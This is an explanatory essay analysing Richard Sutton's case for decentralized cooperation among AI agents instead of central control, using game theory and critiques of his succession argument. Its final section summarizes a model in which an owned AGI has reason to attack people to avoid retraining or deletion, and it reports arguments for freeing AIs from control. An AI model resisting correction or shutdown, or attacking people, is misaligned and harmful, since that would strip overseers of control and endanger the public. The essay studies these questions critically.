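# Decentralized cooperation among AI agents as an alternative to control-focused AI safety

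## What controlling AI and cooperating with AI mean

Decentralized cooperation is a proposal for living safely with advanced artificial intelligence. Many agents, human and artificial, would keep different goals and deal with one another for mutual benefit, with no single authority setting those goals. Its best-known advocate is the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton, who offers it as the alternative to what he calls centralized control. Most AI safety research instead studies how developers can give an AI system the right goals, and how people can correct or stop a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Both camps use "control" and "cooperation" loosely, and some of their disagreement disappears once the words are defined.

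### Agents that learn from reward

An agent is any system, human or artificial, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that Sutton helped to found, the goal is expressed as a reward, a number that the agent receives after it acts and learns to maximize over time. A programmer who wants a program to play chess can reward only wins, and the program learns how to play openings and endgames by trial and error.

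Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook and in March 2025 received the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. In 2026 he and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning for as long as they run. Large language models mostly don't learn this way. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen once people start using them. He thinks no amount of training beforehand can make up for this, because the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it and the agent must constantly correct its picture of the world.

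An agent of the kind Sutton wants may well act in ways its makers never specified, even without malice or malfunction, because the reward defines success but not how to achieve it. The agent also chooses many of its own intermediate aims. At a conference in July 2026, Sutton proposed giving the agent full power to define the subproblems it works on, based only on actions, observations and reward (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). In an interview with 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he suggested that an agent's progress in learning could serve as an internal reward, much as a baby drops a toy once it has nothing more to learn from it. Because the agent keeps learning after release, it keeps changing after it has passed its safety tests.

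### Four meanings of control

Speaking in Edmonton in 2025, Sutton gave examples of the control he objects to. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* quotes him on "letters to pause AI, or to align them to people's goals", on limits to computing power, and on "safety" in general. These examples are broad. At least four arrangements are called control, and they differ in who holds the power and how much it covers.

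In the narrowest form of control, a developer shapes its own model's goals through rewards, training examples and written principles. Researchers call the aim of this work alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match those of chosen people or principles. Oversight is people's ability to monitor, correct or stop a system once it exists, whatever its goals.

A state can also impose safety rules on developers or cap compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Government-enforced plans to slow development are another example. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel quotes the AI company Anthropic as wanting to preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

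Finally, a single government, company or machine might run all advanced AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the machine version, in which a powerful AI loves humanity and looks after it as a "benevolent dictator". The essay finds a trace of this idea in the writing of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who tentatively raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people.

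Alignment and oversight do not require a central authority. Fifty companies could each train a model to follow its own principles and keep its own off switch, which would produce fifty sets of goals with no authority over all of them. State regulation falls in between. A safety rule comes from one place and binds everyone, but it can still leave many independent developers, just as food-safety law leaves many restaurants. Whether regulation concentrates AI development depends on the details of the rule. A compute ceiling that applies to everyone may stop the leaders from pulling away, but a licence that only three firms can afford reduces the number of developers to three. Only rule by a single authority excludes independent developers outright.

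Central control, strictly speaking, means that one authority, or a few, decides what AI systems may want, do or become. Alignment becomes central control when two or three developers make every system that matters, or when one body dictates the goals that all developers must instil. Sutton's list of examples doesn't make this distinction, though his position is less sweeping than the list. At a public session in Toronto in 2023, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton asked who has the standing to define AI's goals. He also accepted that some systems, such as self-driving cars, should not have the freedom he wants for others.

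### Who cooperates with whom

Researchers, companies and countries can cooperate over AI by sharing safety findings or agreeing on limits. This cooperation may itself produce control, since a treaty that caps compute is an agreement among governments that everyone else must follow. People and AI systems can also cooperate, by trading, working together or living under the same law. Sutton had this in mind in Toronto when he suggested that some AIs might be closer to citizens than to tools. Finally, AI systems can cooperate with each other, which may help people, harm them or leave them unaffected. Pricing programs that settle on a high price, for example, cooperate at customers' expense.

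With software, it can be hard even to count the parties. The computer scientist Conitzer asks in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many. The cars may pool all their data but act for separate owners, or share one objective but keep their data separate for privacy.

Conitzer also gives an example in which two agents want nearly the same thing but end up with a bad outcome for both. Each supplies part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the worse part sets the quality of the whole. Both agents care mostly about that overall quality, but the one that supplies the lower quality gets a bonus of 22 points, or 11 each if they tie. If both choose 100, they score 111 each. An agent that drops to 90 loses 10 points of quality but gains 11 points of bonus, so one of them drops. The other then does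 best by dropping to 80, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach zero, where they score 11 each. A developer who got every system's goals almost right would still face this problem.

Training may make matters worse. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's site, criticizes building agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. The world includes other agents, which change their behavior when people deploy a new system, so the system's training experience stops being a good guide.

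### Why self-interested agents cooperate

Agents with different goals have a reason to deal with one another because of gains from trade, the benefits both sides get from an exchange beyond what each could get alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap but would rather have a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap but would rather have a blue one. Both would prefer a swap to keeping what they have, but each would do better still by getting the other's cap and keeping their own. If neither can hold the other to the deal, both may end up with the caps they started with.

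This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives a common set of payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
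| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason correctly get 1 each when they could have had 3. A coordination failure is a result like this, which is worse for all the agents involved than one they could have reached together.

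Incentives change when the same two players meet repeatedly. Each can follow a simple policy called the grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. How well this works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values the next round's payoff relative to this one's. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

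A player who keeps cooperating collects 3 every time, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects collects 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player who cheats gains 2 points in the current round but loses 2 in every later round. Cheating therefore has no net benefit if the player values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

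John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that the grim trigger is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game: neither player gains by abandoning it alone. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who came to the subject through worry about nuclear war, built a research programme on the same idea. He asked how cooperation can emerge "in a world of egoists without central authority", and answered that reciprocity can produce it if the "shadow of the future" is long enough (Axelrod, 1992). Anyone who hopes for order among AIs without a central authority is relying on a similar argument.

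A discount factor of 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that this simple threshold is a poor predictor of behaviour in the laboratory. It is calculated on the assumption that the other player will cooperate, so it leaves out the payoff of 0 for cooperating with a defector. A stricter test assumes that a player considers the other equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect, which raises the threshold to 0.6 with the payoffs above. In Andres's experiments, people cooperated more when the payoff for cooperating with a defector was less bad, and overall cooperation was higher when they could send messages.

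### What repeated play takes for granted

For cooperation to last, the players must expect to meet again, with no last round that both can foresee. If both know that the hundredth round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people rarely defect this way until the last few rounds. Both players must also be patient. Maor (2010) explains in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that when players' discount factors (the weight they give to future payoffs) differ, the grim trigger, in which a player answers one defection by defecting forever, holds only if each player's own factor clears the threshold. Repeated meetings are harder to ensure between software agents, because an operator can delete an agent with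 a bad record and start another under a new name. However, Conitzer describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if it matches their own, which makes cooperation stable even in a single meeting.

Players must also detect cheating quickly. If a defection stays hidden for one extra round, the cheater earns 5 points twice before the punishment begins, and the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. False alarms are also harmful, because under the grim trigger one misread move ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, a milder strategy that copies the other player's last move, won Axelrod's computer tournaments, but it handles mistakes poorly because one slip sets off a long run of alternating defections. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula, two tit-for-tat players who each make occasional mistakes average 2.25 points a round in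 the long run, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

Punishment deters defection only if it leaves the defector sufficiently worse off. If a player does nearly as well without its partner, so that mutual defection gives it 2.5 instead of 1, its threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. In larger groups, where many agents contribute to a common pool, punishment is also hard to target, because withholding one's own share harms cooperators as well as the defector.

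Human societies usually rely on institutions to secure these conditions. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with some means of enforcement, that shapes how agents deal with one another, such as contract law or a credit register. A register stops a cheat from starting over under a new name, an auditor helps uncover cheating sooner, and a court can impose a penalty that the injured party could not impose alone. These institutions work without anyone choosing the goals of the people who trade.

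All of this assumes that neither side can eliminate the other or ignore the court. The grim trigger deters defection only if the partner survives to carry out the punishment. Suppose one successful defection removes the partner, and the survivor then earns 3 a round alone with what it has taken. Defecting now yields 5 and then 3 in every later round, while cooperating yields 3 in every round, so defecting is better however patient the agent is. If the survivor could earn only 1 a round alone, because it needed its partner's work, the threshold would again be 0.5. Whether a very strong agent has reason to cooperate with a weak one therefore depends heavily on how well the strong one could do alone.

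## Richard Sutton's argument for decentralized cooperation

Sutton has made his case for decentralized cooperation mainly in talks and interviews. In Shanghai in 2025 and Los Angeles in 2026 it filled the middle of a three-part talk, between the future of machine learning and the place of AI in the universe. He calls philosophy a hobby and says he spends his days "in the scientific trenches", as BetaKit reported from Edmonton. The steps of the argument therefore lie scattered over several years. Put in order, they are these:

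| | Claim | Where Sutton made it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People have different goals and abilities, and economies work best because of it. | Shanghai, September 2025 | Observation |
| 2 | Cooperation, helped by language and money, is humanity's great strength. | Shanghai, September 2025 | Observation |
| 3 | Cooperation can fail, so markets and governments should support it and punish those who wreck it. | Shanghai, September 2025 | Observation and value judgement |
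| 4 | AIs with different goals could cooperate with people, and with each other, as people do. | Toronto, 2023; Prague, 2024 | Analogy |
| 5 | Calls to control AI resemble calls to control people, and both rest on fear. | Edmonton, May 2025; Los Angeles, February 2026 | Analogy |
| 6 | Central authorities abuse their power or grow rigid. | Singapore, June 2025 | Observation |
| 7 | People should therefore resist central control, and change the world AIs live in until cooperating is rational for them. | Singapore, June 2025 | Value judgement |

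Historians and economists can check Sutton's observations. His analogies hold only as far as AIs resemble people in relevant ways, and someone who accepts all of his facts could still reject his value judgements.

The date of the Prague talk, *Intelligence, Cooperation, and Human Flourishing*, is uncertain. An online library lists it under March 2025, but *prg.ai meetup* (Krutský, 2024), an account written for the organizers, places it at the end of the city's Days of AI 2024.

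### Different goals as a source of gain

Sutton treats differences in goals between people and machines as a resource, while alignment researchers usually treat them as the danger. The Shanghai reporters 金 and 杨 (2025) write that his example was the economy, which works best when people have different goals and abilities. Two people can both gain from swapping caps only if their tastes differ. Differences in ability also give people reasons to trade, since a baker who could mend pipes as quickly as any plumber would have less reason to hire one.

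This holds for tastes and skills, but goals can also differ in ways that give two parties nothing to exchange. If one company wants the last building plot in town for a hotel and another wants it for a warehouse, the difference in their plans doesn't help them. Krutský raised this problem after the Prague talk, asking whether diverse goals would lead to cooperation or to competition over scarce resources. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that designs drugs don't compete for theorems or drugs, but both need chips and electricity. Human economies settle such conflicts with property law and courts, so even Sutton's first claim depends on institutions.

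The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) describes decentralized cooperation, as Sutton presented it, as "a more sustainable and robust alternative to a common purpose". One plausible reason is that a mistaken goal does less damage when it is one of thousands than when a whole society shares it. Sutton doesn't object to a common purpose in every setting. In a 2026 discussion with Sequoia Capital about hiring for his company Oak Lab, he said "We want to be super aligned", explaining that this would help the team work well together. Many organizations in an economy likewise have members who share an aim, but trade with outsiders who don't.

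### Cooperation and the institutions behind it

According to *外滩大会* (李, 2025), another report of the Shanghai talk, Sutton called language and money the superpowers of human cooperation. Language lets people make promises and warn each other about those who break them, and money lets a baker hire a plumber who doesn't want bread. Sutton added that humans cooperate better than any other animal, and that markets and governments support cooperation and punish those who undermine it.

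Sutton acknowledges that cooperation is difficult. In Edmonton he said that humans often "suck" at it. In Shanghai, 金 and 杨 report, he said that it isn't always achievable and that people must seek it, support it and build institutions for it. This doesn't contradict the view that humans are the best cooperators on Earth, since they can cooperate better than other species and still do it badly. But it makes his conclusion harder to support. If people often fail to cooperate after thousands of years of practice with language, money and law, AIs will not cooperate reliably just because someone leaves them alone.

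Sutton also calls cooperation the source of everything good in the world, which is an exaggerated value judgement. Armies and price-fixing cartels also depend on cooperation to succeed. The benefits he describes go to the parties to a deal, and outsiders may gain or lose. This matters if AIs make deals with each other and people are the outsiders.

### From people to machines

Sutton compared people and AIs most directly in Toronto in 2023. He argued that people with different goals usually find enough common ground to live together, so AIs with their own goals could too. According to Rifat, he added that human and AI values don't need to match perfectly, since people also reconcile their values imperfectly. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and he considered the common belief that free AIs would bring catastrophe an unnecessary assumption.

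At the same session, Sutton also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This moral argument is separate from the one about safety, since enslaving a thinking machine could be wrong even if freeing it were dangerous. Sutton would exclude self-driving cars from this freedom, but in Rifat's account he gives no test for which systems qualify. Difficult cases include a program that manages a pension fund, which needs considerable discretion and could ruin thousands of people.

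In Prague, Sutton imagined a diverse society of agents that help each other purely for mutual benefit, and called this the best route to a safe future. An audience member asked whose "brain children" these agents would be, given how few cultures take part in building AI. Sutton replied that more intelligent agents would be more objective than people, whatever their creators' origins.

That answer fits poorly with his account of intelligence. In the same talk, he defined it as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behavior, which leaves the goals open. He was more explicit in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Patel's podcast: "The reward function is arbitrary." A squirrel's reward, for example, may have to do with nuts. An agent could therefore come to understand the world much more accurately while pursuing whatever its makers chose to reward. If those makers come from a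 few cultures, their choice of rewards still matters.

The comparison with people has other weak points. Human cooperation developed among creatures of roughly similar strength who age and can't copy themselves. Sutton's analogy holds only if these conditions don't matter much or if institutions can make up for their absence among AI agents.

### Controlling machines and controlling people

On 22 May 2025, at a conference in Edmonton, Sutton compared proposals to control AI with restrictions on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. He found the arguments for the two kinds of control "eerily similar" and thought fear drove both. He had already made the comparison with free speech in Prague, and he repeated the general point the next year in Los Angeles. In the abstract of that talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) wrote that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people".

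In Shanghai, Sutton called the fear of AI "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". According to 李, Sutton saw forced alignment as an expression of distrust, in which people divide the world into "us" and "them".

Even if Sutton is right about who benefits from fear of AI, the fear may still be justified. Fire insurers profit from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. AI companies can also profit when the public is calm. Hemmadi (2025) points out in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* that some of the best-known warnings come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also hold Turing Awards and have posts at Canada's other two national AI institutes. Sutton told BetaKit that the "doomers" were out of line and that he was disappointed in fellow researchers who helped to demonize their own field. He was criticizing their conduct,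 which gives no reason to think their forecasts are wrong.

Sutton's examples of control over people are also mixed. Censorship stops people from expressing themselves, and tariffs tax exchanges between willing parties. But governments often use economic sanctions to punish a state that has attacked a neighbor or broken a treaty, and with no world government, few other penalties are available. Some sanctions therefore punish those who wreck cooperation, which is what Sutton wants institutions to do.

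People also accept much control over one another. They license surgeons, inspect restaurant kitchens and imprison murderers. If the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, the parallel supports laws for AIs as much as freedom for them. A defender of Sutton could say that he objects only to control over goals and accepts rules about conduct. That would fit his praise of governments, but his list of bad examples includes limits on computing power, which restrict what developers do rather than what goals their systems have.

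Part of the disagreement depends on how much weight a person gives to liberty. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, describes him as a libertarian in *Learning from experience*. A libertarian will want strong evidence before accepting a restriction, while someone more afraid of an irreversible accident will want strong evidence before going without one.

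### What authorities do with power

In Singapore on 6 June 2025, Sutton explained why he distrusts central authorities. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him as saying "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He feared that the authorities would take too much power and become authoritarian, or introduce "a sort of sclerotic friction in our lives". He also thought that fear could divide parties who are able to live together peacefully.

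Tyranny and sluggishness are different failures, and fixing one can worsen the other. For instance, courts and legislatures that restrain a regulator also slow it down. History has many examples of both failures, but Sutton did not compare them with the harm that occurs where no authority acts, so his observation can't show that central control of AI is the worse risk. His examples are also one-sided, since they all concern safety rules and campaigns for them. A private company that owned the only very capable AI would also hold central power, even if no regulator had helped it.

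Sutton's own research institute, Openmind, is a practical response to concentrated power. He co-founded it in 2023 to do basic AI research and give all of it away, so that no country can "dominate and control this research output." He wanted to put its headquarters in Singapore because researchers there don't have to sign agreements that keep their work from certain countries. Free publication spreads ideas, but using them still requires hardware. If the best agents can run only in enormous data centers, a few owners will hold most of the power even when everyone can read the algorithms.

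Oak Lab's main engineering target, if the company reached it, may do more for decentralization than any of Sutton's political arguments, though he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, discussed it as a matter of efficiency. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Millions of people could afford to run such a machine. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the full goal, a mind with a trillion parameters at that power, is impossible with current memory chips, but he thought it could become possible in five to ten years.

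### Changing the world instead of the AI

In the Singapore lecture, Sutton blamed the dangers of AI on people and said that "we ought to change the world in which" AIs live. He argued that people who grow up where cooperation is irrational will not cooperate, and he wanted a world in which AIs find cooperation natural.

Reinforcement learning makes this idea precise. An agent's reward depends partly on how the world responds to its actions. If those responses change, the best action can change even though the agent's goal stays the same.

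If a court fines every defection by *f* points in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 − *f* by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 − *f* by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, even if the agents never meet again. If the court catches defectors only with probability *p*, the expected fine *pf* must exceed 2, so a court that catches half of them must fine them more than 4 points.

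The court achieves this without knowing or changing what either agent ultimately wants. But it must be able to detect defection and take away something the agent values. A fine does little to deter an agent whose reward doesn't depend on anything money can buy. The agent must also be unable to deceive, corrupt or overpower the court. A very capable agent shapes much of the environment that others live in, and it may find it easier to change the rules than to obey them. Sutton doesn't design such institutions, though legal scholars and engineers have proposed several.

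Sutton's contrast between changing the AI and changing its world is less sharp than it sounds. Whoever builds a reinforcement learner has to choose a reward, so builders can't leave an AI's goals entirely alone. Sutton could reasonably object to one body making that choice for everyone, and prefer that thousands of builders make it separately. The agents he wants to build also never stop learning, so experience changes them as upbringing changes a child. A developer who raises an agent among partners that reward honesty is changing the agent's world, but is also using a training method that many alignment researchers would recognize as their own. The remaining disagreement is over how closely anyone should specify the result.

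### Why he expects many minds

Decentralized cooperation would be impossible if one AI could know and do everything. Sutton thinks no AI will be able to, mainly because he believes the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, which he calls the big world hypothesis. He considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains other agents. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 May 2026, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that nobody can fully model other people or agents, because their minds are as complex as one's own.

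As a rough illustration, suppose every mind has a memory of *n* bits. An exact record of one other mind could take up all *n* bits, leaving no room for the rest of the world or for deciding what to do. Recording a thousand other minds exactly could take a thousand times the available memory. Larger computers don't help if everyone has them, because the minds to be modelled grow as well.

Every agent must therefore rely on approximations, and which ones are useful depends on where it works. An agent in a hospital in Lagos and one that schedules freight in Rotterdam will learn different things, even if they start out identical. When Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether he imagined a single mind that could do everything, he answered that there would be "a single design" and many minds. Javed added that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally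 complex.

This is a good argument that knowledge will stay divided, but a much weaker one that power will stay divided. An agent can dominate another without fully modelling it, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without modelling the grandmaster's brain. One company could also run a million copies of an agent, each with its own local knowledge but all with the same reward.

Sutton told Patel about a similar arrangement. An AI that gets more computing power could use it to enlarge itself, or to create a copy that studies something on the other side of the planet and reports back. At the limit, he said, there would be many copies that are "highly decentralized, but report back to the central master", which would be extremely powerful.

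He then warned that when a mind takes in what another has learned, it may also take in viruses or hidden goals that change it, a problem he expects to become a major concern. "You can lose your mind this way", he said. An AI that wanted to use a copy's knowledge of Indonesia, to take his example, might do better to ask the copy questions than to merge with it. Minds would then have a reason to remain separate and deal with each other as independent parties, which would support Sutton's case.

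The same risk is also a problem for Sutton's argument. If new information can alter an AI's goals, an agent that has cooperated for years may stop after a single bad exchange. Its record would then be a poor guide to its future behavior, and reputation is one of the main things that sustain cooperation without a central authority. Sutton presents the risk as a cybersecurity problem, but it is also a reason for someone to keep checking on agents after their release.

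Easy copying also affects how much AIs gain from trade. Sutton told Patel that a digital intelligence might learn about the world once and then pass everything on to the next, whereas every human child has to start again. If an agent can safely copy a skill, it has no need to pay another agent to use that skill. The gains from trade between AIs would then be smaller than the comparison with human economies suggests, though they would be larger if corruption made copying dangerous.

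### The succession argument

Sutton doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable, and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a dominant, unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
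4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

He had presented the same four points in Shanghai two weeks earlier, as principles for realistic forecasting. The first describes the present, and the other three are predictions. He has been cautious about timing. In 2025 BetaKit reported his earlier estimate of a 25% chance of something like human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. In Singapore he said that superintelligent agents would take several decades.

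Sutton infers from the lack of a unified view that nobody can stop the process, but governments can agree on a limit without agreeing on how to run the world. They only need to prefer a world in which everyone observes it, just as Bill and Rose can swap caps without sharing a philosophy. Sutton says in his political argument that parties with different goals can cooperate if institutions support them, yet he assumes in his succession argument that they won't manage it on this question. He may be right both times, since people are often bad at cooperating, but then failure is likely rather than inevitable.

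His fourth point is also open to question. Among people, power comes from elections, inheritance, armies and organizations, and the cleverest individuals rarely hold most of it. The claim looks stronger for species, since humans have far more power than other apes. But Sutton himself says humanity's great advantage is cooperation, so that power may come more from how well humans organize themselves than from how intelligent they are individually.

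Sutton makes value judgements in welcoming succession. He divides the history of the universe into ages of particles, stars, replicators and design. Replicators, such as plants, animals and people, reproduce without understanding how they work. For example, parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence arises. Designers understand what they make and can improve it. He thinks humans should be proud to have begun the age of design. In Prague he went further and described superintelligent machines as nobler successors to inefficient humans. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

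Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or nation states. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. His point about political influence is fair, but people with little influence can still have a lot to lose. Someone who has never affected her country's foreign policy may still depend on its hospitals and on employers who need her work.

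Patel then suggested that people treat AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said that parents still manage to teach honesty. Sutton didn't reject this. He added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. He also warned people against feeling entitled to the future, and thought it better to work on goals close to home, such as their own lives and families, than to insist on how the whole future should go.

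The voluntary principle is hard to reconcile with inevitable succession. A person can choose to augment herself or hand tasks over to an AI, but she can't choose whether others build machines that take over most of the world's resources. If consent matters, those who build superintelligence also need to justify imposing it on people who object. Sutton considers it "kind of aggressive" to demand that the future follow one's own wishes, and a critic could say the same of building humanity's successors.

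### Power and mutual need

The most serious tension in Sutton's position is between his succession argument and his comparison with an economy, whose members need one another. If power and resources flow to the most intelligent agents, those agents may eventually need little that ordinary people can offer, and so have the least reason to cooperate with people when people most need them to.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, responded to Sutton's talk in Toronto in 2023. He agreed with much of it, including the difficulty of deciding who chooses an AI's values. But he thought that discussions of AI risk too often equate intelligence with dominance, which he called a patriarchal way of seeing the world. He said that people who worry about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances" of this in the historical record. Sutton agreed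 and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance.

The historical claim depends on what counts as extermination. Few species have set out to destroy a less intelligent one, but people hunted New Zealand's moa and the North Atlantic's great auk to extinction and wiped out many other species by clearing their habitats. A less intelligent species can die out even if the more intelligent one never wanted to harm it. Sutton himself compared humans to the Neanderthals in 2025, when he wondered to Patel whether *Homo sapiens* might give rise to a new group of people.

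Agüera y Arcas's objection also applies to Sutton. Someone who expects the most intelligent agents to gain power links intelligence with dominance, or at least with an advantage that could lead to it. Sutton accepted the criticism in 2023, and two years later he made that link a step in his succession argument.

Sutton's other views suggest some answers to this problem. If the world is so big that knowledge stays divided among agents, no single AI will be able to do without the others, and the AIs may maintain courts and markets for their own use. Those institutions might then protect people too, provided the AIs had some reason to include them. People could also augment themselves and remain among the most intelligent agents, although this would help only those who were willing and could afford it. Or they could accept a loss of power, as parents do when their children grow up. Anyone who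 gives that last answer, however, is no longer arguing that people will be safe, only that they should be content with what comes after them.

When Sequoia Capital's Alfred Lin asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for them. He did not say what people would contribute to it.

### What he leaves open

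Reports of Sutton's talks differ on who is supposed to cooperate. BetaKit describes people or machines with different goals, while Hemmadi describes researchers who pursue their own AI goals. NUS News describes decentralized cooperation as distributing authority and decisions across various levels, with Openmind as the example. Researchers who share their results need little more than a willingness to publish, but a society of free AIs would need rules on property, contracts and liability, and some way to identify an agent that can copy itself.

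Sutton also doesn't explain how to get from the present to that society. Today companies own AI systems, choose their rewards and keep what the systems earn. An AI that belongs to a company can't really trade for itself, so someone would have to decide when to grant it that right and what to do if it misused it. Sutton's exception for self-driving cars suggests that he would want these decisions made case by case, but he hasn't said who should make them. A single regulator would be the kind of authority he distrusts, and if developers decided, they would be judging their own products.

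An audience member in Prague asked how unrestricted collaboration differs from anarchy. In a talk in Shanghai the following year, Sutton said that governments punish those who wreck cooperation, which begins to answer the question. He has yet to explain how a government could punish an agent more capable than itself.

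## Cooperation secured by law, trade and designed markets

Sutton wants to change the world so that cooperation is rational for AIs, but he leaves the design to others. Some lawyers and economists propose that courts enforce AIs' contracts. Other writers propose that AIs police one another, and researchers at Google DeepMind have outlined markets with rules built into the software. Several of these designs give people more authority over AIs than is consistent with Sutton's rhetoric.

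### Law before values

In October 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted them "short, stupid, short-lived, easily killed, and without independent values", according to his summary, quoted in *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?* (2009), a blogger's sarcastic reply. The blogger mocked Hanson's dismay and pointed out that popular stories, from Frankenstein's monster to the Terminator, keep returning to creations that may not be friendly to their makers.

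Hanson thought the students were wrong, but he also disagreed with a group of experts he had just met, who mostly wanted to give robots the right values. He compared the choice to emigration. Someone who has to leave her country looks for a place where her skills are in demand, goods are cheap and few people rob each other. She doesn't look for sickly neighbors or study surveys of their moral opinions. By the same reasoning, people should want robots that obey the law and are capable, since capable robots make good trading partners. Robots' values matter much less if they get what they want mainly through trade.

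Robots may later become so capable that people have little work to sell them. Hanson compared people in that situation to retirees choosing a country, who need cheap goods and a law that protects their savings. He hoped that robots would use the same law among themselves and with people. Sutton's argument lacks a reason for AIs to keep rules that protect people, and a shared law supplies one. If robots let a court seize a pensioner's shares because she is weak, weaker robots have to worry about their own shares. But human societies have often kept one law for insiders and another for slaves or foreigners, so people would have to secure a shared law while they still had influence.

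The distinction between law and values is also less clear than Hanson's advice suggests. A robot might obey the law to avoid punishment, which requires someone able to catch and punish it. Or it might obey because its makers trained it to respect the law, which is itself a value.

### Why ownership could lead both sides to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein turn a similar idea into a game with payoffs. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks. They assume that an AGI can plan strategically, that its goals differ at least partly from its owner's, and that it has moderate power, so people can't reliably control it but it can't defeat them without risk.

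Current law treats such a system as property. The company that owns it may retrain or delete it and keeps everything it earns. An AGI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth less to the company than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the company has a reason to replace it. The AGI can't offer to pursue its own goals in its spare time or at its own expense, because it owns neither time nor money. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. It therefore has a reason to disable everyone who might help the company, possibly all of humanity. The company benefits from shutting it down, but most of the danger falls on other people.

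In the model, each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes retraining an AGI as well as killing people. A partial attack would make little sense, since the victim could recover and strike back. The AGI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AGI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
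| AGI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Reciprocity doesn't help, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

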